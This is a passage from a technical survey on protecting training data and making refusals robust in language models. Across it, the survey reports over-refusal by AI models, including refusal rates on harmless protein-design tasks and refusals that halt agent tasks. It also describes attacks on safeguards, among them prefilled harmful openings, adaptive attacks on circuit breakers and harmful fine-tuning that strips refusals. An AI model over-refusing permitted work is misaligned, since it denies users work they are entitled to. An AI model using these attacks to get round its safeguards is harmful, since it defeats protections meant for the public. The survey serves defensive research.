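Here $P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token given all the tokens before it. $G_i$ is 0 for a dropped token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens kept. The model still receives the dropped tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. To reproduce the passage later, it has to guess each dropped token, and one wrong guess usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

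The program must drop the same tokens from every copy of a passage, because otherwise the model would learn from one copy what it missed in another. It therefore applies a hash, a fixed mathematical function, to the preceding tokens (13, for example) to determine whether to drop the next one.

Suppose a model gives each memorised token a probability of 99.9 per cent and guesses each dropped token correctly 95 per cent of the time. It would reproduce a 256-token passage 77 per cent of the time if no tokens were dropped, but only about 1 per cent of the time if every third token were dropped. At that drop rate, it would still reproduce a 50-token passage 41 per cent of the time and a 16-token passage 75 per cent of the time. The method therefore protects long, unpredictable passages much better than short or formulaic ones.

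Hans and colleagues tested goldfish loss, which excludes some tokens from the training loss, under extreme conditions by training a seven-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. With ordinary training, the model memorised 84 of them word for word. With one token in four excluded, it memorised none. In a more realistic test, they mixed 2,000 articles, repeated 50 times each, into 20 billion tokens of other text. With one token in three or four excluded, a smaller model reproduced the articles hardly better than one that had never seen them.

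Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, but the model learned more slowly. With one token in four dropped, it had to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. The method also does little to hide whether a text was in the training data. The better of two membership inference tests identified over 60 per cent of the training articles while wrongly flagging only one in a thousand others. A search through many possible continuations recovered more text when fewer tokens were dropped. The team says the method has no guarantees.

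Developers have since used the goldfish loss at full scale. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained with it on 15 trillion tokens. The developers excluded only one token in 50 from the loss and used the preceding 50 tokens to choose which. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the same settings on books, using a score of how much of the original text appears in the output in the right order, where 1 is a perfect copy. After 128 exposures, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters scored above 0.95 on most passages, while models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. In the test reported in *Apertus*, the two open models scored about 0.18, no higher than for text they had not seen.

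These settings leave two gaps. If the program drops one token in 50 at random, 36 per cent of 50-token passages lose no tokens. Because the choice depends on the previous 50 tokens, changing one word in a copy also changes which of the next 50 tokens the program drops. A model that sees many slightly different copies can therefore learn the whole passage, and *Apertus* reports that the method failed on near-duplicates. The goldfish loss works best on exact repeats, which quickly weaken differential privacy.

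### Near access-freeness

Differential privacy is stricter than copyright requires, because revealing even one diagnosis violates someone's privacy, whereas using a few words or a plot idea from a novel is not normally infringement. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) therefore proposed near access-freeness, a looser guarantee that concerns only a model's outputs.

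For each protected work $C$, the developer needs a "safe" model trained without access to it. The actual model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every work, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$ that it can produce,

$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\text{safe}_C(y \mid x)} \le k$$

No output may be more than $2^k$ times as likely as it would be from a safe model, meaning one that never saw the work. The same limit applies to the chance of producing anything substantially similar to the work. If the safe model would produce a near-copy of a song once in a trillion answers and $k$ is 10, the actual model would do so at most 1,024 times in a trillion, or about once in a billion.

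Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive, so the method uses only two. The developer splits the data so that each work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For every possible output, the combined model takes the lower of the two probabilities, then scales them all up to total 100 per cent. Suppose the first model recites a lullaby half the time, the second recites it once in a trillion answers, and they otherwise agree. The combined model recites it about twice in a trillion answers, which corresponds to a $k$ of 1.

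In an experiment with two small language models, the combined model predicted text slightly better than either one alone. The average $k$ was 0.228 bits per token, while the average token carried 3.225 bits of information. The safe model would produce a typical 100-token passage with probability about $2^{-322}$, and the bound would limit the combined model's probability to about $2^{-300}$. But the team calls this interpretation crude because it relies on averages. The two models disagree most, and $k$ is largest, on passages that one of them has memorised.

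Unlike differential privacy, this method adds no noise to training. It does not keep data out of the weights, which may still contain the whole training set. It also requires a clean split of the data. If a work appears in several documents that the developer cannot keep in the same part, two models may not be enough.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that uses a single safe model trained on openly licensed text. At each token, it combines this model's predictions with those of a stronger ordinary model. A budget limits how far the combined predictions may move away from the safe model's, and unused budget carries over to later tokens. The method starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like text the stronger model has memorised.

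The test used passages from 16 copyrighted novels and paired Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. At a setting that removed at least three-quarters of the excess copying, 53 per cent of the factual claims in biographies written by the combined models were correct, compared with 9 per cent for the safe model alone. Generation was only about 1.1 times slower. The measured reduction in copying is better evidence of protection than the formal guarantee, because the guarantee limits the average difference from the safe model rather than the worst case, and the allowed difference adds up over a long answer.

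### Why copyright does not fit the guarantee

Legal scholars and computer scientists object that these guarantees do not match what copyright protects. In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) point out that copyright protects an author's expression but leaves facts and ideas free for others to use. A guarantee that limits the influence of a whole work also limits the influence of its facts and ideas. It may suppress a summary of a historian's findings or a lawful parody, because a model that had never seen the original would be unlikely to write either.

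Letting the safe model for a song learn enough from it to write parodies may not fix this, because the final model also has to stay close to the safe models for all the other works. If those models have not learned from the song, they make the parody improbable, and the guarantee requires the final model to do the same.

The guarantees can also be too lenient. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince, which he based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Removing the photograph from the training data would not produce a safe model, because a model trained on the portraits could still reproduce protected parts of the photograph.

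*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still let a user recover its entire training set. Near access-freeness limits each answer separately, so if every answer may reveal up to $k$ bits about the training data, someone who asks enough questions can combine the answers to reconstruct it. Cohen constructs such a model for any chosen $k$.

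The two-model method can also fail on a single prompt. Cohen imagines a training procedure that builds a lookup table from the ideas in each work to its full text. A user asks for rhyming advice about getting through life that covers fear, loneliness and being in charge of one's own actions, and the first model returns Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* with certainty. The second model was not trained on the book and gives its text only a minute probability. The method takes the lower of the two models' probabilities for each text, which leaves only the book, because the first model gives every other text a probability of zero. Rescaling then raises the book's probability to 100 per cent. This does not contradict the original theorem, because $k$ is enormous for this prompt, but the user receives a copy without having supplied any of the book's wording.

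No developer would build such a model deliberately, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. However, some experimental evidence counts against it. In an attack that Cohen reviews, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi repeated a prompt to an image model and kept the closest result, which raised the rate of copying from 0.4 to 13.6 per cent. They tested a modified version of the protection, so the result does not establish how well the original works.

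### Cohen's clean room

No training method can prevent copying when a user pastes in a poem and asks the model to repeat it. Cohen therefore proposes protecting only users who do not cause the copying themselves. The idea comes from clean-room design, in which engineers who have not seen a product build a compatible one from a description of what the original does.

A user is "blameless" if they would have at most a small chance, β, of producing something substantially similar to a protected work when using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. Training gives clean-room protection if every blameless user has at most another small chance, κ, of copying when using the actual model. The definition counts everything the user does, so it covers repeated prompts and prompts that describe a work's ideas.

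Cohen proves that differential privacy provides this protection if the training set is "golden", meaning that no more than one item in it derives from any protected work. It could contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. If the items derive from $N$ protected works in total, the guarantee holds for

$$\kappa \ge (e^{\varepsilon}N + 1)\beta + N\delta$$

With 200,000 works, an epsilon of 5 and a negligible delta, the risk can be about 30 million times β. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10 per cent risk of copying would need a β of about three in a billion. (Cohen gives about one in a million, which does not match the formula.) Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, so the guarantee is barely useful at this size. With 20,000 works and an epsilon of 2, a β of one in a billion would limit the risk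 to about one in 7,000.

These smaller numbers are realistic for fine-tuning, where Cohen considers a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items expensive but feasible. He calls it hopeless for pretraining. VaultGemma would not qualify, because its guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, while a novel fills more than 100 such sequences and popular passages recur across the web.

Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user was blameless, so Cohen suggests a simpler rule for deciding who pays for copying. The company that provides the model would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the model's training data. Experts for both sides could establish this by examining the data.

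## Training a model to refuse, and how far refusals survive further training

Data filtering and private training still leave a capable model with knowledge that could help an attacker, so developers also train it to refuse some requests. This training works very well on plainly worded harmful requests but less well on disguised ones, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove the refusals cheaply.

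### Example answers and preferences

A base model that receives a harmful question will often answer it, because answers usually follow questions in its training text. To change this, developers fine-tune it on example conversations in which the assistant helps with harmless requests and declines harmful ones. They then apply preference training, in which human raters or another model compare two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices, then train the main model to earn high scores from it. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the main model's weights using the pairs of answers, without a reward model.

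Training a model to refuse greatly reduces harmful answers to undisguised requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to small open-weight models with and without such training. Meta's Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of them, and its chat version to none. For Google's Gemma, the rates were 85.4 per cent for the base model and 2.1 per cent for the chat version.

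### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds jailbreaks to the training examples and teaches the model to refuse them. The model may learn to resist those attacks but few others. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tested two versions of the open-weight model Mistral 7B, one with ordinary training and one that other researchers had trained against a particular automated attack. That attack succeeded on 88.7 per cent of requests to the first version and 7.8 per cent of requests to the second. The success rate of a different automated attack fell only from 85.8 to 68.7 per cent. The attack-trained version also scored lower for conversation, at 6.0 out of 10 compared with 7.6, but its lack of preference training may explain part of the difference.

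### Priority for trusted instructions

Many attacks give the model instructions that contradict the operator's. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared a model that obeys them to a computer that lets any program run with full privileges, and proposed training models to defer to the more trusted source. OpenAI currently ranks the model provider's instructions first, followed by those of the business that built the product, those of the user, and any in text returned by tools such as search engines. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. If the provider has told it to keep a PIN secret, it should refuse to give a user the PIN but still reply in French if the same user asks it to.

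*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to obey trusted rules even when other messages tried to make it break them. Each task was simple and consisted of a trusted rule and a short program that checked whether an answer obeyed it. During training, an attacking model without safeguards tried messages on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and used the program's feedback to improve them, so the attacks became harder to resist as GPT-5 Mini improved. Some tasks penalised needless refusals. For example, the model could lose points for withholding a password that the instructions said was not confidential.

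After training, the model's average score for obeying the trusted instruction rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent across 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, it rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, so about one attack in eight still worked. When the provider's instructions included a safety policy, unsafe answers fell from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent, even though the training tasks were mostly about matters such as passwords, formats and forbidden words. The model lost some quality in ordinary conversation, where the share of its answers that graders preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

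### Reasoning over a written policy

Preference training gives a model many judgements and leaves it to infer the rule behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rule itself. It applies to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
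2. It gives the model safety-related requests together with the relevant part of its written policy, and collects the model's reasoning and answers.
3. A grading model that has the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall the policy without having it in the context.
4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the grading model scores new answers against the policy.

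In one published example, a user disguised a request with a simple cipher. The o1 model decoded it, wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to trick it, found the relevant policy and refused. OpenAI reported that o1 was better than earlier models at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. But o1 also reasons before answering, unlike GPT-4o, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from learning the policy.

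A developer could instead include the whole policy in every prompt, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that this slows the model down and that the model may overlook the relevant clause. The paper also trains weaker models on stronger models' reasoning about the policy, and finds that larger teacher models handle the training requests more safely.

### Safe completions

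A model trained mainly on whether to refuse can depend too much on how a request is worded. Given two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance, OpenAI's o3 answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded suspicious. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's replacement for this training, which evaluates the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model learns to answer harmless requests fully, to give only general information where details would be dangerous, and to decline the rest with a reason and a safer alternative.

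During reinforcement learning, one grader scores each answer's helpfulness $h$ and another its safety $s$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose someone asks how burglars defeat a certain lock. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness but 0.1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving the same reward. Advice on which locks resist burglars, with a general account of why, might score 0.6 and 1, giving a reward of 0.6, so training would favour it.

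The team trained two otherwise identical models, one with the old method and one with the new, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made answers to dual-use requests safer and left overall safety on harmless and malicious requests about the same. On a smaller sample of prompts, human reviewers judged 90 per cent of the new method's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent of the old method's. They found the new method's answer more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the old method's 30 per cent.

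The automated helpfulness scores rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but this overstates the benefit. A bare refusal gets the lowest mark, so adding safety advice raises the score even if the user gets nothing they asked for. The severity ratings are more useful evidence. On prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. Those two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled pair differed in the same direction.

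*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. The model still refuses the same requests, but its internal activations are adjusted during generation so that refusals include an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues proposed circuit breakers in 2024 to act on what happens inside the model instead of on its choice of words. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a representation. The method uses a set of harmful texts and a set of harmless ones, and compares the representations in the original model, $r_{\text{old}}$, with those in the model under training, $r_{\text{new}}$. For harmful text, training minimises

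$$\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(r_{\text{old}}, r_{\text{new}})\bigr)$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the representations of harmful text away from the directions the model used to produce it. For harmless text, training minimises the distance between old and new representations to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. If a jailbreak gets the altered model to start a harmful answer, the answer should break down into nonsense or a refusal.

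In the original tests, the rate of harmful answers from Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent, averaged over nine kinds of attack and a test with no attack. Its conversation score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. But *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that later researchers used an adaptive attack that succeeded every time against both of the models Zou and colleagues had released.

### Why refusals can be shallow

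Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2's chat model began more than 96 per cent of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the team made the base model begin its answers with such a phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 per cent to as little as 2.1 per cent, because text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one. Much of the benefit of safety training could therefore come from teaching the model a few opening words.

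The probability of a complete harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest once that token is in place:

$$P(\text{answer}) = P(\text{first token}) \times P(\text{rest} \mid \text{first token})$$

Training can bring the probability of a full harmful answer close to zero by reducing only the probability that the model starts one. If the model is still likely to continue a harmful answer once it has started, an attacker who gets it past the opening will probably get the rest. When Llama 2's chat model had to continue from the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42 per cent of the time. When given the first 40 tokens, it did so 57 per cent of the time.

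Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. The example refusals that people write decline from the first words, so they don't show a response that starts to help and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with an apology almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward model has almost no harmful continuations to penalise.

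Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by adding 256 unnatural examples to the training data. About half the times an example was used, its answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. The 57 per cent rate fell to 4.5 per cent. An automated attack on the prompt still succeeded 18.4 per cent of the time, down from 36.5 per cent. On a general test of answer quality, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

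*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides preference training into stages. Three models trained this way averaged 9.0 on a measure of how strongly they avoid harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens, compared with 3.3 after standard preference training.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the model's own activations to detect a harmful answer partway through. Software can insert the special marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the activations there with a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose. Activations for harmful and harmless answers differ mainly at this marker, and the difference becomes clearer as the answer gets longer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the check out, because it depends on software around the model.

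### Over-refusal

Developers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds or shoot a portrait. XSTest, the first such test, has 250 of these requests, and the later OR-Bench has 80,000. Both can show whether a model refuses because of alarming words, but they contain few of the technical questions that matter most to scientists.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 47 protein-design tasks. Each task came in three versions that differed mainly in the protein. The harmless version used an ordinary human protein, the borderline version used one from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version used a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. The models were also given 15 requests that openly sought harm. The table shows refusal rates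 for some of the models.

| Model | Harmless protein | Dual-use protein | Openly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate for harmless proteins from its rate for dual-use ones. A single refusal rate would rank Kimi as the safest model, although Kimi hardly distinguished between the two kinds of request. DeepSeek avoided over-refusal because it refused almost nothing. Grok 4.20 has the highest score, at 79 points. Claude Opus fell from 67 points in version 4.6 to 23 in version 4.7 because the newer version refused many more harmless requests. Version 4.6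 already refused every dual-use request, so further refusals could only lower the score.

That measure is also flawed because it counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct. Many of these requests are for a protein that binds to a toxin, which a scientist might also want when starting work on an antidote. Gemini's 17 per cent could therefore reflect either carelessness or good judgement. The test also includes no jailbreaks. Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful request, but FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for biology in the related Grok 4.3.

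The figures describe whole services, including their filters. Nearly all of the Claude refusals cited safety policy in similar wording, which suggests that a filter produced many of them. Filters may also explain why accounts of the same model can differ so much. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5, the safety document that accompanies the model, that the model very rarely refused harmless requests on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks in one outside test of AI agents, and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in another.

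Training a model to refuse more malicious requests often makes it refuse more harmless ones too. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cyber-related coding tests, but also refuses harmless requests more often. This trade-off can vary between models. Anthropic says the later Claude Opus 5 still responded harmlessly to a high proportion of harmful requests, while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

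Developers have to decide how many honest users to turn away to stop one attacker. If one biology request in 10,000 is malicious, a model that refuses 3 per cent of harmless requests will refuse about 300 of them for each malicious one it receives. This may be acceptable where an attacker could cause a catastrophe, but not where the information is in any library. Claude Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that the model's classifiers would block some harmless uses. They still blocked fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch.

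Over-refusal is more disruptive when a model runs a long task by itself, because one refusal can stop the whole task. If each of 20 steps has an independent 3 per cent chance of refusal, the task has a 46 per cent chance of stopping before the end.

### Fine-tuning services

Some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, for example to write in a company's style. The developer does the training, but the examples the customer supplies can still undo refusal training. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, six updates on harmful examples raised the Llama 2 chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. Customers can also weaken refusals by accident. Fine-tuning the same model to summarise conversations raised the rate to 23.4 per cent.

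Providers screen customers' training data for harmful content, but researchers have built datasets that pass the screening and still make a model harmful. A provider can also change the training procedure. Because harmful fine-tuning alters the first few tokens of an answer the most, Qi and colleagues limited how far those tokens could change. Their method multiplies the update for each token by

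$$w = \frac{2}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

Here $r$ is how many times more probable the token has become since fine-tuning began, and β sets how strict the limit is. At the start $r$ is 1, so $w$ is 1 and training proceeds normally. For the second to fifth tokens, β is 2, so when a token is ten times as probable as at the start, the update shrinks to 2 per cent of its normal size. After the fifth token, β is 0.1, and the same increase reduces the update only to 89 per cent.

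With this limit, fine-tuning on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent without it. Fine-tuning on conversation summaries raised the rate to 3.2 per cent, and the model's summaries were almost as good as after ordinary fine-tuning. The model learned less from maths problems, answering 37.4 per cent correctly compared with 41.7 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma showed no such loss. The experiments covered only small models that are now old, but the method needs few extra resources and a provider can combine it with filters on the finished model's answers.

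### Open-weight models

A person who downloads an open-weight model also controls its fine-tuning, and can leave out any such limit and any filters. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public information does not suggest that the leading open-weight developers test their models rigorously for safety.

How much this matters depends on how capable open-weight models are. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put them six to twelve months behind the best closed models. The gap has since narrowed. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If these gaps persist, a dangerous ability that the developer of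 a closed model guards with filters and account checks will be available without those safeguards within about half a year.

Researchers have tried to make refusals survive retraining. Tamper-resistant training often simulates an attack during safety training. The program takes some harmful fine-tuning steps, measures how much of the refusal behaviour has gone, and adjusts the original weights so that the same steps would remove less of it. Developers have often reported that these defences withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning.

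Independent tests have been much less favourable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences, including circuit breakers. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack, because a defence may resist only the settings its designers tested. They counted an attack only if it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that complied with everything but were too incompetent to be much use to an attacker.

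Every model failed against at least one attack. On the StrongReject grader's scale, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for the most harmful answers, each model's worst score was above 0.74. The best-performing defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack the defended model scored only 18 per cent on the knowledge test, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended one, partly because it failed to give answers in the required format. The team itself then applied seven published defences to three models, and none reliably withstood the attacks. Larger models seem no safer, since Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 after one attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

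Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. One defence, after the team tuned its settings, reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced that of a Llama model only to 0.41. A fine-tuning service could impose similar limits on its customers, so these defences may be more useful there than in open-weight models, where they are most needed.

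The policy paper *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls safeguards built into open-weight models promising but at an early stage. Another policy paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), adds that researchers are exploring mathematically verifiable safety limits but have not demonstrated them on models as large as the leading ones.

O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtering the training data holds up longer against fine-tuning, but a model that can search the web may still find the information that was filtered out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that no tamper-resistant safeguard yet addresses this. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model without the background knowledge may search badly, but nobody seems to have tested this directly in large models.

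## Removing knowledge from a trained model

After refusal training, a model's weights still contain the knowledge behind the answers it refuses to give. Unlearning tries to remove this knowledge after training, for example when a developer discovers that its filters missed a hazardous subject, a private record or a pirated book. Most methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it. On one current open-weight model, a widely used method cut the score on a test of weapons-related biology from 83 to 44 per cent, but ordinary further training on other subjects raised it back to 78 per cent.

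### Three aims with one name

"Unlearning" can refer to three goals. A hospital may need to remove the influence of one patient's letters from a model. A developer may want to remove a whole body of knowledge, such as weapons-related virology. A company may only want to stop its chatbot from producing a particular sentence.

Only the hospital's job has an exact definition. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the records to delete, and $D \setminus F$ the data without those records. Unlearning is exact if

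$$\text{Unlearn}(\text{Train}(D), F) \quad \text{has the same distribution as} \quad \text{Train}(D \setminus F)$$

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so even two runs on the same data produce different weights.

A body of knowledge has no such list of records. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out that a request to forget Stephen King could cover the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the films. Choosing which of these to remove is a policy decision.

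Removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs are separate tasks, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) shows that doing one does not accomplish the other. A developer can delete every record that contains a certain phone number and retrain, yet the new model may still produce the number because it has learned from other records what phone numbers look like. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures, but it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some of them were personal photographs that included him. Conversely, a chatbot that never mentions a patient may still have the patient's letters in its weights, which would probably not satisfy a law that requires their removal. A filter that blocks the patient's name also has to store that name.

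Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "unlearning" for deleting the influence of specified records. Their example is a model trained on someone's worked maths solutions without permission. If the model no longer answers those questions, it will pass a simple test of forgetting, even though it may still use the reasoning it learned from the solutions on every other problem. It should instead be compared with a model trained without the solutions. The term is probably too well established to narrow now, but anyone offered an "unlearned" model can still ask which other model it should resemble.

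### Retraining without the records

The surest way to delete a record's influence is to remove the record from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model, this costs about as much as the original training run, so a developer cannot do it for every deletion request. The developer can instead collect requests and apply them all in the next run.

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation needed for retraining by dividing the training data into separate shards and training one model on each. The system combines the models' outputs by vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The training program also saves the weights at intervals during training on each shard, so it can restart from the last copy made before it reached the record.

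With 20 equal shards, a single deletion takes at most a twentieth of the computing. The saving shrinks when requests arrive together, because $k$ requests spread at random over $S$ shards affect, on average,

$$S\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}\right)$$

of them. Twenty requests would affect about 13 of the 20 shards, and 100 requests would affect nearly all. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious loss for a language model, and every answer requires running all 20. Bogen and colleagues add that a developer has to adopt such a method before training, so it cannot help with an existing model such as Llama 3.

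Retraining also removes only the data that the developer finds and decides to delete. If someone asks for their photographs to be deleted, the developer has to decide whether the request covers a family picture, or a street scene that shows them walking past.

### Changing the weights directly

Most methods adjust the trained model's weights instead of retraining it from scratch. They usually need a "forget set" of text to remove and a "retain set" of text that represents what the model should keep.

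Pretraining raises the probability $p_\theta(x)$ of each training text $x$. Gradient ascent reverses this for the forget set by minimising the average of $\log p_\theta(x)$. This minimisation has no natural end point, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. If the developer does not stop in time, the updates destroy the model's general abilities. A common variant adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

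Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the updates weaken as they succeed. It treats each forget text as an answer that a human rater rejected, and minimises the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right), \quad \text{where } r = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Here $r$ is the text's current probability divided by its probability in the original model. The method's update is $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$ times as strong as gradient ascent's. This factor starts at 1, because $r$ starts at 1. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.2 per cent of its starting value once every token in a 100-token passage is half as probable as in the original model.

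Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disrupts the model's internal representations, much as circuit breakers do. The developer picks a random direction $u$ and trains some of the model's layers to minimise

$$\underbrace{\lVert h(t) - c\,u \rVert^2}_{\text{forget set}} + \alpha \underbrace{\lVert h(t) - h_{\text{old}}(t) \rVert^2}_{\text{retain set}}$$

where $h(t)$ is the representation of token $t$ at a chosen layer, $h_{\text{old}}(t)$ is the original model's version, and $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the two parts. Text about dangerous biology then produces much the same meaningless signal whatever its content, so the later layers have little to work with. Yoon and colleagues call this obfuscation. A model that had never studied the subject would still make sensible guesses from general science, and an RMU model often cannot.

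### Putting the knowledge where it can be removed

These methods have trouble separating dangerous biology from ordinary biology because both depend on the same weights. A developer can avoid some of this overlap by controlling where the model stores knowledge during training, as Roland and colleagues did with their removable modules.

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a related method that reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, such as biology. Text that a classifier confidently labels as biology updates only the reserved part. Text confidently labelled as something else trains the rest of the network with the reserved part switched off, and text the classifier is unsure about updates the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Labelling mistakes do less harm with this method than with filtering, because a biology article that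 the classifier missed still tends to update mainly the reserved part.

The main test used a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring its knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as with the strictest data filter, compared with 13 million after RMU. Learning everything else took about 6 per cent more computing. The model was very small by current standards, although in separate experiments less knowledge leaked out of the reserved part as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

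Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea for models that have already finished pretraining. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. It has four steps:

1. REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text uses more often than general text does.
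2. Training continues on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text updates only the old ones.
3. The developer deletes the new experts.
4. A light application of RMU disrupts some of the hazardous knowledge that remains.

The developer can keep the complete version for approved researchers. On the open-weight model Qwen3.5, putting the new experts back raised the score on weapons-related biology from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent, which is strong evidence that the knowledge had moved into them.

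### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure

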